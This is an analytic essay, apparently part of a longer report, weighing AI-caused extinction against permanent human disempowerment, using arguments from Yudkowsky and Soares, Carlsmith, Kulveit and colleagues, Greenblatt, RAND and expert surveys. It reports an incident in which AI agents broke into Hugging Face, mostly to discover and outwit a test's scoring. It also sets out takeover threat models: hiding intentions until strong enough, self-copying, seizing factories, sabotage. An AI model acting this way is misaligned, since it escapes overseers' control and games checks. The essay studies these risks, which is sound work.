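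Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known argument that humanity could not survive defeat. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts from the fact that developers train an AI system until it performs well, but do not write its goals and cannot yet read them reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman system to end up with strange preferences that matched its training but have little to do with human welfare. Nearly any such preferences would be easier to satisfy with more energy and materials. People use both, and they might also build a rival superintelligence.

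The system might kill people to remove a threat, or its industry might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. It would also have reason to hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win, so people might not get a smaller defeat to learn from first. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers usually learn by failing and trying again. Nobody would be left to try again after the first failure with a sufficiently powerful system.

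Each step is open to dispute. A system might have goals that are partly good, or reveal itself too early. Developers might learn a lot from weaker systems, as OpenAI had the chance to do after its agents broke into Hugging Face and people stopped them. The argument about a permanent victor applies only after a system has won. A failed takeover could kill millions and still leave people in charge of rebuilding.

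The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares accepts that AI would defeat humanity but questions whether it would then kill everyone. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has pointed out in online exchanges with Soares that a victorious system might give up very little by sparing humanity. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a system able to collect the rest could leave the planet its sunlight and lose almost nothing. A system trained on huge amounts of human writing might care about people enough to do this, even if it cared far more about other things. It might also keep people alive in case it later met other powerful agents that wanted to trade for them.

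Yudkowsky has answered that needing few resources to spare people is not a reason for an AI system to do it. He compares this to a man with $170 billion, who won't give a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. Sparing people might also require giving up much more early on, while the system still depended on the Earth and people could still interfere. Even a slight interest in people could have unpleasant results if the system wanted to preserve an altered version of them.

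The reply weakens the claim that defeat almost certainly means extinction, because even a small amount of concern might be enough to save lives. But survivors would still have no postwar period in which to rebuild on their own terms, because they would depend on sunlight set aside for them by a system they could not correct. If that is a likely result of defeat, the argument about a permanent victor supports the claim that the loss would last more strongly than the claim that everyone would die.

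### Why the 2023 statement named extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025). Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Critch and Tsimerman describe as the three most cited AI researchers in history.

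The centre's preface explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement could open up discussion and show how many experts shared those concerns. Critch and Tsimerman give a similar reason for publishing their scenarios. Everyone in a meeting may privately think extinction is possible but worry about seeming eccentric if they mention it first. This reluctance matters because governments rarely take expensive precautions against a danger that officials are embarrassed to name.

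"Extinction" is also an unusually clear term. Unlike "loss of control", it can be defined without a dollar threshold or a theory of how the disaster happens, so someone worried about engineered viruses and someone worried about a rogue superintelligence could sign the same sentence.

But a warning about extinction may seem like a false alarm when a smaller disaster occurs. If an AI-assisted attack killed 10,000 people, the death toll would be 200 times California's threshold for a catastrophe but far below what the signatories had warned about. An official might conclude that they had exaggerated, even though the attack should make their concerns more credible. Each powerful new model that killed nobody could have the same effect to a lesser degree. The warning also can't gain credibility by coming true, because nobody would survive to see it.

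Brookings reported in July 2025 that policymakers tended to dismiss existential concerns as overblown, and that the Paris AI summit that year had moved away from them. It welcomed this shift for the time being, because resources were limited and other harms were more urgent. It also argued that there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician, but that claim has dated. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still directed the work. Brookings's point about limited resources does not depend on its assessment of AI agents.

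Defenders of the statement can answer that it placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already prepare for at many levels of severity. Nothing in it implies that officials should ignore an attack that kills 10,000 people. Defenders can add that a government warned only of vague "serious harms" may prepare for fraud and blackouts but nothing worse. Neither Schubert's experiments nor Coleman's surveys measured how much each unfulfilled warning reduces credibility.

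## The case for drawing the line at permanent loss of control

If an AI system defeated humanity but let people live, billions would go on living with no say in what the system did next. Some writers on AI risk think this outcome belongs in the same category as extinction, even if nobody had died, because neither the survivors nor their descendants could ever reverse it.

### From lost lives to lost potential

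This view starts from how philosophers define existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Bostrom's 2013 definition, which covers the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's shorter 2020 version is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

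Both definitions concern the futures still open to humanity, and neither mentions a number of deaths. Extinction eliminates all of those futures, and permanent rule by an AI system or a dictator might eliminate nearly all the good ones even if people survived. Parfit and Sagan's concern about the lost future therefore applies to both outcomes.

But it is hard to say when a future is still open. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a wonderful future would stay open to an all-powerful AI system because the system could choose it, just as anyone can choose to jump out of a window. If such unlikely futures count, a takeover might destroy no potential. If Ord instead measured potential by the expected value of the future, astronomers would cause an existential catastrophe by discovering that the universe was much smaller than they had thought. Carlsmith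 suggests a looser test, in which an existential catastrophe drastically reduces the value of the paths that civilization could realistically take. A takeover then counts if the new rulers are very unlikely to give power back or use it well.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's argument about AI has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems make plans and understand how gaining power would help them.
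2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Their power grows until they have permanently disempowered almost everyone.
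6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The fifth step of the argument does not require a massacre. Carlsmith reasons that power helps with almost any objective, and that an AI system could gain it in many ways, such as copying itself onto other computers, taking over automated factories, or influencing politicians. It could also get much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want.

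Carlsmith thinks the systems could lose. He expects smaller failures to come first and to provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Countries have held back from human cloning, and some cut their use of nuclear power after accidents. But these corrections might fail if AI improved too quickly for anyone to learn from its mistakes, or if safer systems cost more and cautious developers lost business. A system might also behave well for years after its release, until it had a good chance of defying people successfully.

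The sixth step in Carlsmith's argument is that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. He gave it a 95 per cent chance of being true if the other five were, and admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much. The case for drawing the line at permanent loss of control depends on this step, but his report offers little argument for it, despite giving it the highest probability of the six.

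Carlsmith mostly offers a reply to optimists, who think that an AI system in charge of the world might do something good with it. Some expect all highly intelligent minds to arrive at similar values, perhaps because those values are correct. Carlsmith doubts this. If programmers build a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win. He finds other grounds for optimism harder to assess, such as the possibility that the AI systems are conscious and happy, or that they share some human values.

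He also doesn't claim that humans should rule for ever. Sharing power with conscious, cooperative AI systems might turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them. The distinction is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with a line drawn at permanence. If people deliberately handed over power in 2060 and nobody could take it back, their great-grandchildren would be as powerless as the victims of a takeover and, like them, would not have chosen it.

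### Losing control without a takeover

Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if no system sought power and each one did what its owner asked. The paper starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because all three depend on human labour and thought. People rarely notice how much this dependence protects them because it has always been there.

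In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and can afford it because an employer pays for the buyer's own work. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, most of the money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers would have bought. Companies that insist on human decisions lose out to competitors that don't. The early years might even be pleasant. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

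Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to avoid giving orders that the army would refuse, and many governments built schools because they needed skilled workers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would not need its citizens for money or force. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they grew.

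Culture has also depended on people to carry its ideas. An ideology that ruined its followers usually declined with their community. AI systems can already write songs and stories and hold conversations, and they may come to do much of the reading and recommending too. A harmful idea could then spread among machines no matter how many people it hurt.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a government restrains the economy, or voters restrain the government, the problem can move somewhere else. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Families can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. If voters ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it power over what they read. If they demand more direct democracy instead, that content has more influence over the state. The companies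 can still spend their profits on lobbying and advertising. A country that refuses to replace people with AI may keep them in charge but become poorer and weaker than its rivals.

At the end of this process, people can't command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to feed themselves. This would count as the unintended disempowerment that concerns Carlsmith, though it is an odd case, because people would have chosen every step without anyone choosing the result.

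The oil states are evidence that governments neglect people they don't need. But those governments still rely on human soldiers and officials, and no country has yet replaced most of its workers, so the argument extends a familiar pattern to conditions that nobody has seen.

### Two kinds of slow disaster

Kasirzadeh also argues that an existential catastrophe could build up slowly. In what she calls *accumulative* risk, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the usual picture, *decisive* risk, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster.

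Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer believe anything they read can't agree on what to do. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have coped with the blackout, or with any one of the earlier troubles on its own.

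Kasirzadeh's disaster ends in a collapse that everyone would notice, while the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could end with the power on and the economy growing. The difference matters for reversibility, because people might rebuild after a collapse, as they have before. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than earlier civilizations, citing Covid-19's worldwide disruption. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread quickly, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild. Kulveit and colleagues give a better explanation of why a loss of control might last, which is that the machines that had displaced people would still be there and would still do the work better.

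### Doubts about permanence

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for treating people as onlookers. He argues that in both, each harm leads to the next and no one resists. He finds this hard to believe after two centuries of resistance to machines. English textile workers, the Luddites, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize better than the Luddites did. He can imagine politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or independence to it.

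He also doubts that events would unfold the same way everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States regulates AI lightly. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they fear "global and permanent", but if even one large region kept control of its affairs, it might help the others regain control of theirs.

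Kulveit and colleagues can partly answer Jedlička's objection. They expect some resistance but think that AI-equipped police could defeat it and that competition would put any country that held out at a disadvantage. Jedlička also accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect, which gives their view some support. His objection therefore weakens the claim that disempowerment would be permanent more than the claim that it would happen. People might lose control for a long time and fail in several revolts before one succeeded. His alternative is not very comforting either, because he expects that serious conflict could break out before the most advanced AI arrives.

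Whether a loss of control is permanent depends heavily on whether resistance gets harder over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of powerless people has a 5 per cent chance of regaining control. The chance that they are still powerless after fifty generations is only about 8 per cent, so the loss would probably not be permanent. If the chance instead starts at 5 per cent but halves with every generation, as the machines improve and people forget how to run things without them, the chance that they never regain control is about 90 per cent. The first generation would face the same odds in both cases and might not be able to tell which one it was in.

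Nobody can observe permanence itself, but Sienicki and Sienicki suggest three things people could check earlier: whether they still have effective rights to decide, whether they could replace the AI systems they rely on, and whether their institutions could still revise the arrangement. A country that failed all three checks might still recover, but its people would have good reason to worry.

### What inherits the world

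A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave ruins with nobody to use them. If AI systems killed everyone, the systems might remain, along with the factories and power stations that maintained and powered them, and they might eventually spread beyond the Earth. The future after human extinction would then depend on what these systems were like.

The AIs might feel nothing at all. Bostrom called a civilization that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it a "Disneyland with no children", a phrase that Kulveit and colleagues quote. If the AIs are conscious and lead good lives, the future could still contain a great deal of value, but if they suffer, it could be worse than an empty planet.

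The standard definitions of existential catastrophe allow for successors to humanity. Bostrom's refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI systems, so a flourishing machine civilization might not count as extinction even if every human had died. Ord says that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Neither definition makes killing everyone acceptable. More than eight billion people would still have died, and if people had lost control by accident, there would be little reason to hope that something good would replace them.

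Successors also make extinction and disempowerment more alike. Suppose an AI system takes over and uses most of the solar system's resources for its own purposes. It might kill everyone, or it might leave people the Earth and its sunlight. The difference would matter enormously to the people on Earth, but the rest of the solar system would look much the same either way. Most of the future would depend on the AI system's goals, whether or not people survived, whereas after a nuclear war civilization would have no future without human survivors.

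The philosopher William MacAskill groups outcomes in a similar way in a 2025 series of essays for Forethought, a research organization. The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, separates "Surviving", which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from "Flourishing", which means improving the future that follows. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) makes clear that people who were alive but "permanently disempowered by some valueless AIs" would not have survived in this sense.

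A simple model by MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, multiplies the two:

expected value of the future = S × F

S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If S is 75 per cent and F is 20 per cent of the best possible future (both numbers are invented), the expected value of the future is 15 per cent of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 20 per cent. Making every future that humanity survives as good as possible would raise it to 75 per cent, a gain twelve times as large. Improving F might be much harder than improving S. MacAskill and Trammell allow for how tractable and neglected each kind of work is, and conclude that the two deserve comparable priority.

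MacAskill measures both disempowerment and extinction by the value they destroy, which supports putting them side by side. But his work also suggests that keeping control is not enough, because people could stay in charge forever and still lose most of the future's potential value, for example by mistreating conscious machines. Someone who draws the line at loss of control can reply that people who still have power can discover and correct such a mistake. This is a reason to protect their power first, though it doesn't guarantee they will use it well.

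The word "valueless" matters too. If the AI systems in charge led good lives, or cared about people, a disempowered humanity might be part of a rather good future. Drawing the line at permanent loss of control would then group that future with extinction, where it doesn't belong.

### Comfort without power, and misery without end

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. This distinction makes it possible to test whether losing control is better or worse than dying out.

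In the relative form, people live comfortably without power. They own shares or receive an income from the state, crime is low, and public services work well. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what existing ones mean. Almost all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and reach more people than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them.

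For the people living through it, a comfortable future under AI rule is plainly better than extinction, because they survive and can raise children who will also have good lives. Someone who cares mainly about the welfare of people on Earth might find it hardly worse than ordinary prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose what the economy's resources are used for. If most of the value at stake lies in what humanity might have done with those resources over millions of years, comfort on one planet makes up for very little of the loss, and this future is only slightly better than extinction followed by the same AI rule.

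The comfort might not last, either. An economy that doesn't need people would have to keep providing for them indefinitely, and they could do nothing if it stopped.

In the absolute form of permanent loss of control, people live badly. AI systems outbid them for land and energy, so necessities become hard to afford. Nobody can understand the laws without a machine's help, and the state treats human decisions as a source of error or a security risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, kept alive by a system they neither understand nor influence.

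Whether permanent rule is worse than extinction depends on how bad people's lives under it are. People in terrible conditions often want to go on living, and outsiders should be slow to decide that they would be better off dead. If the lives are still worth living, extinction is worse. But if they contain so much suffering that it would be better if they had never begun, permanent rule is worse, and it gets worse the longer it lasts because it harms each new generation.

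People choosing between risks today would not know whether disempowerment would bring comfort or misery. Suppose extinction scores 0 for each later generation, a comfortable life without power scores 1, and a miserable one scores −3. Disempowerment is then better than extinction only if the chance of comfort is above 75 per cent. If miserable lives score −1 instead, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, and if they are even slightly worth living, disempowerment is always better. These scores leave out the people whom extinction would kill, and counting them would make extinction look worse.

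Drawing the line at permanent loss of control puts very different outcomes on the same side. People might greatly prefer one of them to extinction but consider another far worse than extinction. The line separates final losses from recoverable ones without ranking the final losses by how bad they are.

Kahn's table measures deaths and years of economic recovery. It has no row for either form of disempowerment, since both could begin without any deaths and while the economy was growing. His question about whether the survivors will envy the dead is more useful here than his figures. He answered no because he expected the survivors of a war to rebuild, but people under permanent rule would have no such prospect.

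## How likely each AI outcome is

Kahn's approach applies to AI only if some AI disasters would kill huge numbers of people but leave a society that survives. Some analysts doubt that many would, because they expect a hostile AI system either to fail early, with few deaths, or to kill nearly everyone. Others think a takeover could kill billions of people and leave billions alive. No AI takeover has ever happened, so every probability in this dispute is a personal judgment, and the reasoning behind it matters more than the exact number.

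### How people would die in a takeover

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt and published by Redwood Research in 2025, gives a detailed estimate of how many people would die if AI took over. It defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems (systems that flagrantly go against their developers' intentions) seizing effectively all power, without buying it from people in deals that the systems mostly honour. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about 50 per cent of the people alive, on average, and would have a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction, which he defines as everyone being dead within 300 years as a result. He also counts people as dead if the AI alters their minds, without their consent, so much that they become someone else. He doesn't estimate how likely a takeover is.

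His estimate combines three routes to death:

| Route | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| A system that actively wants to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | Not estimated |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | Not estimated | 5% | About 25% |

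The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, close to his overall figure of 25. He expects about 35 per cent of people to die in the other 75 per cent of takeovers, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll from a takeover to roughly half of humanity.

Industrial expansion is the largest source of extinction risk, and it could kill everyone even if the AI wished no one harm. A system with all the power might build so much machinery so quickly that it boiled the oceans or used up the living world for energy and materials. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the system could eventually reach. A very slight wish to spare people might therefore be enough to save them. He puts the chance of such a wish at 85 per cent, for much the same reasons that Christiano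 gave Soares.

He also sees a 20 per cent chance that a slight wish would not be enough. The system might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed expensive. Several AI systems might be racing each other, so that any one that slowed down would lose out. Or the system might never get around to such a tiny priority, as large human organizations rarely do. The chance that the wish exists and is enough is then

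0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70 per cent. The possibility of a much stronger concern for people, or of a system that doesn't want to expand quickly, raises this to about 75 per cent.

A slight wish to spare people would give them little protection during the takeover itself. A system might kill many people to improve its chances of winning or keeping power. Greenblatt expects weaker systems to be more dangerous during a takeover, since they would find it harder to win without mass killing, and failed attempts could also kill many people. But a system that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to limit the killing.

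The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance of at least slight concern for people. One commenter on the post accepted the argument's structure but put this chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, reasoning that developers who had managed to make a system truly care about people would probably have prevented the takeover too. If you replace 85 per cent with 12.5 per cent, the chance that a slight wish saves people falls from 68 per cent to 10 per cent, and expansion kills most people in nearly nine takeovers out of ten. Nobody knows how to measure this number, and changing it alone brings Greenblatt's result close to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares that defeat means death for everyone.

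### A forecast with two peaks

An average of 50 per cent doesn't mean that a typical takeover would kill half of humanity. A coin toss between no deaths and extinction has the same average. The researcher John-Clark Levin thinks the truth is closer to the coin toss, and in 2026 he gave these odds:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept alive in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
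| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

Levin also says that about 89 per cent of people would die, on average, if AI took over. He does not show the calculation, but the figure follows if "takeover" means the first two rows, the first row kills practically everyone and the second kills half on average:

(29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) ÷ (29 + 8) = 33 ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

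On the same reading, 29 out of 37 takeovers, or 78 per cent, would end in extinction or something close to it. Greenblatt puts extinction at 25 per cent.

Part of this gap may come from definitions. Levin's third row covers futures in which AI never takes over, but it would also include a takeover that killed almost nobody. If 29 of the 63 points in that row were such bloodless takeovers, the average death toll in a takeover would be 33 ÷ 66, or 50 per cent, the same as Greenblatt's figure. Two people could agree on how likely every future is and still report 89 and 50 per cent, if only one of them counted bloodless takeovers as takeovers.

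The rest of the gap is a real disagreement. Levin thinks people facing the destruction of the Earth would fight back, so they would either defeat the AI system early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He expects defences to fail suddenly, just as hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they are overwhelmed and an army protects civilians until it loses. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most such accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers.

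The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers all go through the same crash, whereas humanity is spread across continents and governments. Disasters that strike a scattered population often kill an intermediate share. In Xia and Robock's models of nuclear war, famine kills from about 3 per cent of humanity to well over half. People might also defeat an AI system only after a long war that killed hundreds of millions. And a system that wanted people's obedience could frighten them into surrendering, as human conquerors usually have. Levin's point about defences is better. It resembles the threshold that Winter found for economic recovery, and it would narrow the range of intermediate outcomes without eliminating it.

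Levin's final argument is that a rogue system might not weigh its losses rationally. In his view, AI systems that defy people today have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, so a much more powerful one might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so. The Hugging Face break-in counts against this because the agents' misbehavior was purposeful. According to the outside investigation summarized in SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and outwit it. This is only one incident, though, and the agents were far from superhuman.

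Even if Levin is right about the two peaks, his forecast cannot show that catastrophes on the scale of the Second World War are unlikely. His mildest category extends to the deaths of 1 per cent of the world's population, which is more than 80 million people. The first five rows of Kahn's table, from 2 million to 40 million dead, would all fall in that category, together with futures in which nothing goes wrong.

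### Christiano's estimates of death and lost control

In 2023, Christiano published separate probabilities for people dying and for humanity losing its future. He gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, with 15 points from systems that people build and 7 from systems that AI builds later. He gave an 11 per cent chance that most people would die because of a takeover within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Dividing 11 by 22 gives a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill most people.

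The division is slightly inexact because the 22 per cent has no ten-year limit. But Christiano thought almost all the takeover risk fell within those ten years, so the true figure would be only a little higher, unless many people died later. The result matches Greenblatt's 50 per cent, although Christiano's is the chance that more than half of humanity dies and Greenblatt's is the average share of people who die.

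Christiano's highest figure, in 2023, was a 46 per cent chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly damaged its future in the same ten years. He gave only a 20 per cent chance that most people would die in that time, from takeover or anything else. So at least 26 of the 46 points, more than half, are for futures in which the damage is permanent but most people are still alive. A table of deaths would leave those futures out.

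Christiano warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. His more recent comments suggest greater urgency. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). That statement is about control and gives no probability, so it can't be used to update the 50 per cent estimate.

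### Whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, Kahn's old employer, published a study of the narrower question of whether an AI system could kill everyone. They left aside whether it would want to, and disregarded any disaster that left survivors. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by examining the dangers of nuclear war, disease and climate change.

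Vermeer and his colleagues found that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but not impossible. They thought some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched every nuclear weapon in the world. They could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or deliberate, extreme heating of the planet, though a system would face enormous obstacles in using either. The main difficulty would be killing the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

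The team concluded that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept going without human support after society began to collapse. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, which would be about a million deaths worldwide today. An AI system that won this way could cause extinction later, by any method and over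 any length of time.

The Dutch example shows that an occupier can control a country with few deaths. This supports the possibility of an AI takeover that kills very few people, at least at first, which would fall in Levin's lowest category. The example is less helpful on whether control would last, because Allied armies freed the Netherlands within five years, and nobody would be left outside to free a conquered planet.

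RAND and Greenblatt seem to contradict each other about accidental extinction because they are considering different stages. Vermeer says that none of his RAND team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but the hypothetical AI in them still has to defeat a living society with weapons that people already understand. Greenblatt expects extinction most often as a by-product of industry, after an AI has won and is rebuilding the planet. Both could be right, in which case extinction is unlikely in the first attack but might well follow a takeover. Attacks that fail to win control would then tend to leave survivors, and some would end in the middle of the range.

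The Observatory also objected that RAND had considered only three dangers, when a superhuman system might find others. Kahn's table had the same weakness, since it left out nuclear winter. But as one reader of the reply pointed out, critics who say this ought to name another method. Until someone does, the objection gives us reason to be less sure of RAND's finding, but it doesn't show that extinction would be easy to cause.

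### What the survey questions combine

Surveys can show whether these writers are unusual if the questions cover each outcome separately, but many questions combine them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "P(doom)", the popular name for someone's estimate of how likely an AI disaster is, generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard way to calculate it.

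The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament distinguished catastrophe from extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left alive.

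Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The newest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees a similar question, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge how bad the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be over five years.

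| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | – |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
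| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm by 2030, from dangerous AI capabilities | – | 21.5% |

The tournament is the best evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe short of extinction. The specialists' median probability for extinction from AI is a quarter of their median for an AI catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is less than a fifth. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the median forecaster may be a different person on each question. But they suggest that about four in five AI catastrophes would leave survivors, while Levin's odds imply that about four in five would leave no one or a tiny remnant.

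Neither ratio deserves much confidence. The tournament took place before ChatGPT appeared, its catastrophes could include people misusing AI, and people who are good at predicting next year's events may not be good at predicting events as far ahead as 2100. Levin's ratio is one person's estimate, and it mainly concerns a superhuman system. But the comparison shows that people who have made separate forecasts do not usually expect a sharp divide between few deaths and extinction. The tournament's questions did not cover disempowerment without mass death, because a takeover that killed nobody would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction.

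The AI Impacts wording, by contrast, includes a permanent loss of control even if everyone lives, so it suits people who treat that loss as the main threshold. But if a respondent answers 10 per cent, we can't tell how much of that is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment. The wording also leaves out the middle of the range. An AI-assisted plague that killed two billion people, for example, should add nothing to the answer if the survivors could rebuild and run their own affairs.

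The median in that survey doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Portfolio, which pools three versions of the 2024 question, reports that 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have dropped below 10, perhaps back to 5, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. The doubling may therefore reflect a small change in opinion. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited by AI Impacts replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

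The AI safety leaders gave much higher figures, as expected of people who had chosen to work on these dangers. Their question didn't mention AI, so an extinction caused by nuclear war would also count. In their comments, they defined "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's values survived. Someone using the second definition could agree with the first person about the future and still report a much lower probability.

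Estimates can depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers an audience at Harvard gave before an event on the subject. Their mean response to a question close to the one AI Impacts uses was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' figure for 2023.

Saeri and colleagues used five grades of severity, but the top grade starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses (about what a very destructive hurricane costs) and includes extinction. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that grade by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. These estimates are a strong warning about large harms in the near future, but we can't tell from them how many of those harms would be survivable. The 24 probabilities also can't be added together,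 because a single disaster could involve several of the risks.

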